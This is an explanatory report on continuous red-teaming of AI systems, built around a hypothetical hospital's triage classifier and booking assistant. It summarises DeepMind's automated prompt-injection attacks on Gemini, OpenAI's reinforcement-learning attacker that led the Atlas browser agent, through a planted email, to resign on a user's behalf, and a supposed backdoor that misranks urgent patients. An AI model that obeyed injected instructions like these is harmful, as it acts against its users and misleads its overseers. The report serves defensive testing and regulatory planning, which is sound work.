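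Creating a highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10. DeepMind then used successful attacks to train Gemini 2.5, pairing them with responses that did what the user wanted and ignored the injection. The training data included the email function but not the calendar function, which the researchers reserved for testing. The table shows the success rate of each generator's best attack against the two Flash models.

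| Generator | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89 to 42 per cent. The training worked far better against strings of random characters than against attacks in ordinary language, and TAP remained almost as effective against the calendar function. Shi and colleagues also found that newer, more capable models were sometimes easier to attack because they follow instructions better, including instructions from the attacker.

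DeepMind also tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts with attacks that the generators had developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92 per cent on Gemini 2.0 to 18 per cent on Gemini 2.5. A team that ran only this regression test would have thought the new model much safer than it was.

Attacks developed on an undefended model are still worth running after a defence is added. Shi and colleagues tried three attack generators against each of eight defences added to Gemini 2.0. In eight of the 24 combinations, attacks developed on the undefended model did better than attacks developed against the defence itself. The researchers suspect that the defended model sometimes gave the search for attacks poor feedback while remaining vulnerable.

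Ending the prompt with a warning not to reveal private information cut TAP's success rate on the calendar function from 94.6 to 6.2 per cent. The researchers think this defence probably fits their simple test too well, and it could stop users from sharing their own data on purpose. Their attacks needed only one extra function call, and the same three generators supplied attacks for both training and testing. The tests left out the safeguards Google adds around the model in its products, so the rates don't show how often attacks on those products succeed.

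The study of twelve defences and the 2026 competition on indirect injections later found similar weaknesses in the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### OpenAI's attacker for its browser agent

OpenAI's programme looks for attacks that take many steps. The company's Atlas browser includes an agent that reads web pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, December 2025) described a language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack this agent.

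The attacking model can send a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the draft and tries again several times before submitting a final version. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because an attack of this kind may show no sign of success until its last step.

The attacker found ways to lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. Some of its strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. In one example, it planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

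When the attacker finds a new type of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it and looks for ways to improve the monitoring and other safeguards around the model. The attacks behind the December report led OpenAI to retrain the agent, and it had already given the new version to all Atlas users. The company also plans to imitate techniques it sees real attackers use.

OpenAI's attacker has a big advantage over an outsider because it can read the agent's hidden reasoning. This helps OpenAI find weaknesses early, but it makes the attacker's successes a poor guide to what outsiders could do. The trained attacker in *GPT-Red* (2026) had a similar advantage.

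OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the update. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections. Outsiders know that the programme finds attacks and that OpenAI responds to them, but they can't tell whether the agent has become harder to attack overall. This matters because DeepMind's results show that a model can resist earlier attacks and still fail against new ones.

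### Setting a release threshold

Suppose the hospital's model requests an early date in response to 2 per cent of hostile letters, and a new version might do so for 4 per cent. The booking tool holds these requests for a clerk, but the clerk could approve any of them by mistake, so the hospital wants to notice if the rate doubles.

The number of attempts needed for each version is approximately

n = (a + b)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

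where p and q are the two success rates. The value a = 1.645 limits false alarms to 5 per cent of comparisons in which nothing has got worse, and b = 0.842 gives an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real doubling. With p = 0.02 and q = 0.04, n is 6.18 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 900. If each letter takes ten seconds, the 1,800 letters for both versions take five hours. With only 100 letters per version, the hospital would notice the doubling roughly one time in five.

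If 18 of 900 letters work on the old version, the software raises an alarm when 30 or more work on the new one.

A 5 per cent false-alarm rate is tolerable for one test a year but not for one a week. If the weekly tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93 per cent, and the average number is 2.6. To reduce false alarms, the hospital can use a stricter test, or repeat the test with fresh letters after an alarm and block the change only if the second test also raises an alarm.

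| Weekly test | Letters per version | Years with a false alarm | Chance of noticing a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 5% false alarms | 900 | 93% | 80% |
| One test, 0.1% false alarms | 2,240 | 5% | 80% |
| 5% false alarms, then a repeat | 900, and 900 more after an alarm | 12% | 64% |
| The same with larger tests | 1,220, and 1,220 more after an alarm | 12% | 80% |

The larger test with a repeat seems the best choice for the hospital. In an average week it needs little more than half as many letters as the strict single test, and it gives a false alarm about once in eight years. False alarms can also build up within one night. If the software checks 50 stored attacks separately, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, it will raise two or three false alarms on average, so the hospital should combine the checks into one test or use a stricter limit for each.

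Comparing each version only with the last one can miss a slow decline. If the rate rises from 2 to 2.5 per cent and then to 3, neither step is likely to raise an alarm. The hospital therefore also needs a fixed limit. It can show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 4 per cent only if no more than 26 of 900 letters succeed. A version with a true rate of 2 per cent would pass this test about 97 per cent of the time, but one with a true rate of 3 per cent would fail slightly more often than it passed. The hospital must either accept that it will sometimes block an acceptable version or test more letters.

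Some failures should block a change even if they happen once. The booking tool should never book an early date without approval, and a letter about one patient should never change another patient's appointment. Ordinary code enforces both rules, so a single violation means the code is wrong. The hospital also needs a limit on how many ordinary letters go wrong.

Like the earlier bound for a run of failures, these calculations require many different letters, and they apply only to letters like the generator's.

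### How the loop can fail

An attack library becomes stale when attackers move on to new methods and developers train their models and filters on the attacks it contains. The score then improves even if the system is no safer against new attacks. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that testing tools often rely on published attacks and won't necessarily protect against new methods. The hospital should report results for stored and fresh attacks separately, with the date when each stored attack last worked. It should run the fresh attacks against both the old and the new version of the system, because a better attack generator would otherwise make the new version look weaker.

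The judge can change too. Suppose a language model judges the attempts, the true success rate stays at 2 per cent, and the judge recognises 90 per cent of real successes. If it wrongly counts 1 per cent of failures as successes, it reports a rate of 2.8 per cent. If an update raises that error rate to 3 per cent, the reported rate rises to 4.7 per cent, although the booking assistant hasn't changed. To catch this, the software can give the judge the same 300 hand-labelled failed attempts every week. A rise from three mistakes to nine would suggest that the judge has changed.

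Repairs can also fit the tests too closely. A technician who sees every failed test may add each hostile phrase to a filter until the tests pass. DeepMind reduced this risk by keeping whole functions out of the training data. The hospital can keep a separate set of letters that nobody working on repairs may read, and use it only for release decisions. Even this set slowly becomes less useful if the technician keeps trying repairs until one passes, so the tester should replace some of the letters every few months.

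An attack generator can't find attacks that fall outside its goals or its test range. If the hospital's software tests only for early appointments, it may never detect that a letter can make the assistant reveal another patient's record. It will also miss a component that someone connected without adding it to the inventory. Generating new attacks widens the search, but only within the goals that people have set.

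The loop can also break without anyone noticing. If an update to the text extraction software makes the range reject every letter, all the attacks fail and the system looks secure. Each run should therefore include a deliberately weak copy of the system, with the filters and the booking rule switched off. If attacks that normally work on this copy stop working, something is wrong with the generator, the range or the judge.

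### What human teams still add

When Microsoft released PyRIT in 2024, it said the tool was "not a replacement for manual red teaming", as SecurityWeek reports. It described the tool as a way to automate tedious tasks and point experts to possible risks. Later evidence supports using both automated and manual testing. OpenAI's automated attacker found strategies that its human testers had missed, although OpenAI didn't report what the humans found that the attacker missed. In the study of twelve defences, the human contestants collectively did better than the search program.

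People are most useful where the software has no goal or no check. A tester who talks to the clerks may hear that a practice has started sending letters through a new portal that nobody has added to the inventory. She can ring the booking desk posing as a consultant's secretary, or find out whether the contractor would reset a password over the phone. A nurse has to decide whether a new kind of mistake could harm a patient. People also have to decide what to do when a change fails its test but fixes a more dangerous fault.

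The loop should free the three testers from spending days of the hospital's annual exercise repeating known letters. They can then give more of their ten days to new tools, combinations of weaknesses and attacks on the staff's routines. They can also attack the loop. One tester could secretly remove the booking rule from a version awaiting release and check whether the software blocks the release. Another could add a harmless new tool to the test copy and time how long it takes to appear in the inventory.

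## Assessing critical systems

The number of failures the hospital can tolerate depends on what happens to patients when a component fails. The weekly tests don't measure those consequences, though they can block a new version that does worse than the old one. A critical system is one whose failure could endanger life, essential services or basic rights. The hospital has to establish whether its classifier or its assistant is critical before it decides how strictly to test them.

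### Deciding whether a system is critical

The decision depends on how much harm a failure would cause and how quickly, whether people could take over, and what else relies on the system. Speed matters because staff can often correct a slow failure before it hurts anyone.

Financial regulators use a similar list. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out how large financial firms should choose which functions to test with a simulated attack. Firms consider, among other things, how important a function is to daily business, how easily something else could replace it, which functions are linked to it and how far other firms depend on it. The list leaves out how quickly harm would occur and measures wider impact mainly by the effect on financial stability, so a hospital would need to adapt it.

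| Question | Urgency classifier | Booking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm? | An urgent patient waits too long and could die | A patient gets the wrong date, or a stranger sees a record |
| How fast? | Within days for some chest pain, perhaps before anyone notices | Usually days or weeks for a wrong date, seconds for a leaked record |
| Can people take over? | Only if enough nurses are free to read 300 letters a day | Yes, eight clerks with about 38 letters each |
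| What depends on it? | The booking tool, the assistant and the clerks all use its classes | Patients' appointments and the clinics' schedules |

The classifier is critical. The repaired booking tool has made it more so, because the tool calculates each patient's earliest date from the classifier's output.

The assistant looks less dangerous, but the repair left a gap. The hospital designed the booking rule with the broker in mind, so the tool holds dates that are too early but accepts dates that are far too late. If the assistant reads "within two weeks" as "in twelve weeks", an urgent patient could wait that long without triggering an alarm. The tool should also refuse dates later than the urgency class allows and hold every cancellation for a clerk. The assistant could then no longer delay urgent care on its own, but it could still reveal records. The hospital should therefore treat its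 access to records as critical and can test its other functions less strictly.

### Replicas, shadow mode and live tests

The red team attacks a replica of a critical system, since a successful attack on the live one could hurt somebody. But testing a referral classifier on invented patients can't show how a new version will handle next month's referrals. In shadow mode, the new version receives a copy of every real referral letter and logs its answers, while the current version keeps making the decisions. A nurse reviews the cases where the two versions disagree.

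The assistant uses a dummy booking tool that records each request and moves no appointments. Shadow mode uses real letters, which the rules of the red team exercise forbid, so it needs its own approval and access limits. It also can't show how clerks would react to the new assistant's proposals, because the clerks never see them.

Some questions need the live system, such as whether nurses can take over triage on a busy Monday. The hospital can test this without an attack by switching off the classifier for one morning. If a nurse needs two minutes per letter, a full day's 300 letters take ten hours, so at least two nurses would have to leave other work. The fallback has to be ready before any live test begins, and a named person must be able to end the test immediately.

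### How many mistakes the hospital can tolerate

Suppose 2 per cent of the 75,000 letters a year, or 1,500, concern patients in the most urgent class. The hospital's doctors set a limit of one patient a year seriously harmed by the classifier's mistakes. They estimate that one in ten of the urgent patients it ranks too low would come to harm before anyone noticed. The classifier can therefore rank at most ten of the 1,500 urgent patients too low each year, or 0.67 per cent.

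Testers need about 450 urgent cases with no mistakes to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below this limit. The hospital sees six urgent patients each working day, so collecting that many cases in shadow mode would take 75 working days, longer than the three months between retrainings. The testers therefore also need older urgent cases that nurses have checked and the contractor has never used for training.

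If half of the misranked patients came to harm, the hospital could tolerate only two mistakes a year. The test would then need about 2,250 urgent cases, more than the hospital sees in a year. It would be more practical to make each mistake less harmful, for instance by having a nurse read every letter that mentions chest pain.

This calculation covers accidental mistakes, but a deliberate attack can also cause patients to be misranked. Suppose the extortionist's backdoor makes the classifier rank 5 per cent of urgent patients too low. It would then misrank 0.3 patients a day, or about 18 in the 60 working days before the next retraining. The attack would use up the year's tolerance in 33 working days, so the tolerable harm also limits how long the blue team can take to detect it. The least reliable number here is the estimate that one in ten misranked patients would come to harm, and the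 doctors should revise it whenever they learn of a real mistake.

### Withdrawing functions in a planned order

The Japan AI Safety Institute's guidance on responding to incidents starts from the premise that "incidents are inevitable". A hospital that accepts this will decide in advance what to switch off and who will do the work instead.

| What happens | What the hospital withdraws | What takes over | Time allowed |
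|---|---|---|---|
| A retrained classifier fails a test before release | Nothing | The current version stays in use | None needed |
| Staff find altered training records behind the live classifier | That version of the classifier | The last clean version, with a nurse reading every chest-pain letter | 2 hours |
| The hospital has no clean version | All automatic triage | Nurses read every letter | The same day |
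| A hostile letter gets past the booking rules | The assistant's booking permission | Clerks make the bookings | 10 minutes |
| The assistant shows a protected record | Its access to records | Clerks look up records themselves | 10 minutes |

The assistant has the shortest deadlines because it acts immediately and a technician can remove a permission in minutes. Replacing the classifier takes longer. Staff can meet the deadlines at night and at weekends only if someone on duty has the authority to order each step.

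### Keeping a risk register

A risk register lists the ways a system could cause harm, with a rating, an owner and evidence for each. The red team's findings fill only part of it because many failures involve no attacker. Brennen lists unauthorised decisions, discrimination, user error and data drift (a gradual change in the data a model receives) among their causes.

| Event | Change to the hospital's register |
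|---|---|
| Test: after the repair, one of 60 hostile letters succeeded because a clerk approved the request | "Hidden text moves an appointment" drops from high to medium, and the entry now names the approval screen as the cause |
| Incident: a clerk finds an urgent patient booked twelve weeks ahead, with no attacker involved | New entry, "assistant books too late", rated high and owned by the head of booking systems |
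| Component change: the hosting company replaces the model | Results that depended on the old model become "unknown" until the tests run again |

Organisations may easily overlook the last kind of update because nothing has gone wrong. But a register that still shows "low" based on the old model's results would mislead anyone who relies on it.

Whoever accepts a remaining risk should be senior enough to answer for the harm and should not benefit from ignoring it. In a hospital, for example, the head of booking systems, who may have a launch date to meet, could accept a risk of inconvenience. The medical director could accept a risk of delayed care, but only the board could accept a risk to life. An acceptance should lapse as soon as a relevant component changes, even if its review date is months away.

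The European Commission's rules for financial firms are a partial precedent for assessing critical systems. After a simulated attack, a firm must state for each finding who is responsible for the repair and what could happen without it. The firm's management body must also approve the scope of the test in advance. A hospital could ask its board to approve the scope of its tests in the same way.

### SABER: attacking military AI

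The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) wants to know how well AI systems on a battlefield withstand attack. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* notes that researchers have demonstrated poisoning, model theft and adversarial patches, which are patterns that make a vision system misread a scene. These demonstrations typically took place in simulations or in physical settings far more controlled than a battlefield. DARPA considers the risks to deployed systems largely unknown.

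SABER is meant to build a model AI red team and equip it to carry out attacks in realistic conditions. Its targets are autonomous air and ground systems that could enter service within one to three years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*. The programme's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) states that one group supplies details of the vehicles, while the others form the red team and share what they develop.

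Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told DARPA that nobody has fully explored how an adversary could combine attacks to cause real harm. The hospital has a smaller version of this problem. If an attack makes the classifier misrank 40 of 1,000 test letters, the hospital still doesn't know how many patients would wait too long, because nurses and family doctors would catch some of the mistakes. The exercise has to include those nurses and doctors to measure how many patients would be delayed.

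DARPA's documents on SABER describe its aims and planned exercises. They support the claim that armed forces lack a good way to test deployed AI, but they can't show that SABER's method will work.

### Threat-led tests in European finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires large European financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers attack a firm's live systems by imitating the attackers it is likely to face. Banks that the European Central Bank (ECB) classes as significant must do this at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The European Commission's regulation also covers large payment firms and insurers, clearing houses and leading stock exchanges, unless the authority finds that a test is not justified.

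An outside intelligence provider first studies the firm, typically for about four weeks, and proposes attack scenarios. The leader of exercise control, which the regulation calls the control team, chooses at least three. The testers then attack for at least 12 weeks without the blue team's knowledge. If they get stuck, exercise control may help them, for instance with access to an internal network. The leader may suspend the test if it threatens data or critical services. Afterwards the testers and the blue team replay the attack together and hold a purple-team exercise, and the firm writes a repair plan.

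This is far more demanding than the hospital's ten days, but it may barely test AI components. None of the regulation's recitals or articles mentions AI. A bank's fraud-detection model is in scope only if it supports a function that the bank has selected. At most one scenario may depart from known threats, and researchers have documented few poisoning attacks outside the laboratory, so poisoning would probably be eligible only for that scenario. External testers need experience in penetration testing and red teaming, but they don't need any in machine learning. The regulation also forbids uncontrolled changes to a firm's information, so live training records would be hard to poison, and a replica would be better suited to that attack.

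The timetable is also too slow for a model that changes often. A bank that retrains its model every three months produces 12 versions in three years. After the attack, the blue team has up to ten weeks to report, and the repair plan may come eight weeks or more after that. By then the bank has replaced the version the testers attacked.

BaFin, the German financial supervisor, has addressed part of this gap with non-binding guidance on applying DORA to AI systems, which PayTechLaw's *AI in the financial sector* dates to 18 December 2025. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) explains that BaFin wants firms to include AI in their existing computer-risk governance and testing. The guidance also points to simulated poisoning and evasion attacks and to penetration tests for weaknesses specific to AI, according to QA Financial's *Europe's AI testing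 rules tighten as BaFin frames GenAI as resilience risk*.

The ECB sent banks a letter on 7 July 2026 with one binding requirement, that they submit a cybersecurity action plan. *ECB Requires Significant Institutions to Address AI-Enabled Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) shows that the letter concerns attackers who use AI to find and exploit software flaws, so it should not be cited as requiring banks to attack their own models.

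### What EU law requires, and from when

The EU AI Act sets the main duties for a system like the classifier, but most of them do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

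| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidance and template for monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules apply to high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules apply to high-risk systems in products covered by Annex I, such as some medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, even if they were in use before the rules applied |

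If other high-risk systems are already in use when the rules start, the rules apply to them only after a significant change in design. A hospital and its contractor could easily disagree about whether quarterly retraining counts as a significant change.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act. Article 9 requires the provider, here probably the contractor, to manage risks throughout the system's life and to test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against poisoning and evasion. It lists backup plans as one way to achieve robustness. Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance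 after release.

Article 26 requires the hospital itself to monitor the system and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital planned to delete the classifier's full inputs and outputs after 30 days, it would have to check whether they are part of those logs.

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 72 itself, which is in another chapter. But Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them apply from December 2027 at the earliest, so its duty can hardly take effect sooner.

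The classifier may not be high-risk, because Annex III lists the triage of emergency patients and the hospital's classifier sorts ordinary referrals. However, it may count as a medical device, and if the device rules require an outside body to check it, it will be high-risk from August 2028. The assistant probably isn't a safety component, since under the Omnibus's recitals, systems meant solely for user assistance, service efficiency or convenience have no safety function. A system outside the high-risk rules can still delay an urgent patient, so the hospital needs its own test of criticality as well as the legal one.

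None of these articles requires a red team exercise, weekly automated attacks or shadow mode. Article 55 requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models, and this may apply to the company behind the hospital's hosted model. The Japanese guide's advice to test again after an update and OWASP's advice on continuous monitoring are voluntary for the hospital. DORA's tests are compulsory only in finance. A hospital contract can require a supplier to follow any of this advice, and that is probably the quickest way to make it binding, since the high-risk rules are still more than a year away.

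### Continuous assessment in public services

The evidence for continuous assessment comes largely from AI developers and may not apply to a hospital or a benefits office. Google DeepMind and OpenAI repeatedly attack their own models, but they don't measure how an organisation's use of those models affects the public. The Japanese institute's trial was a single exercise on a staff chatbot, and its final report includes no retest. Tests in finance can be three years apart.

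These cases can't show whether rerunning attacks after every change helps a public service harm fewer people, or how much staff time false alarms take up. The AI Act's monitoring duties could eventually produce better data, but the monitoring plans will be in technical documentation that providers don't have to publish. A hospital that starts earlier could publish how many changes its tests blocked, how many of those were dangerous, and how many dangerous changes got through.
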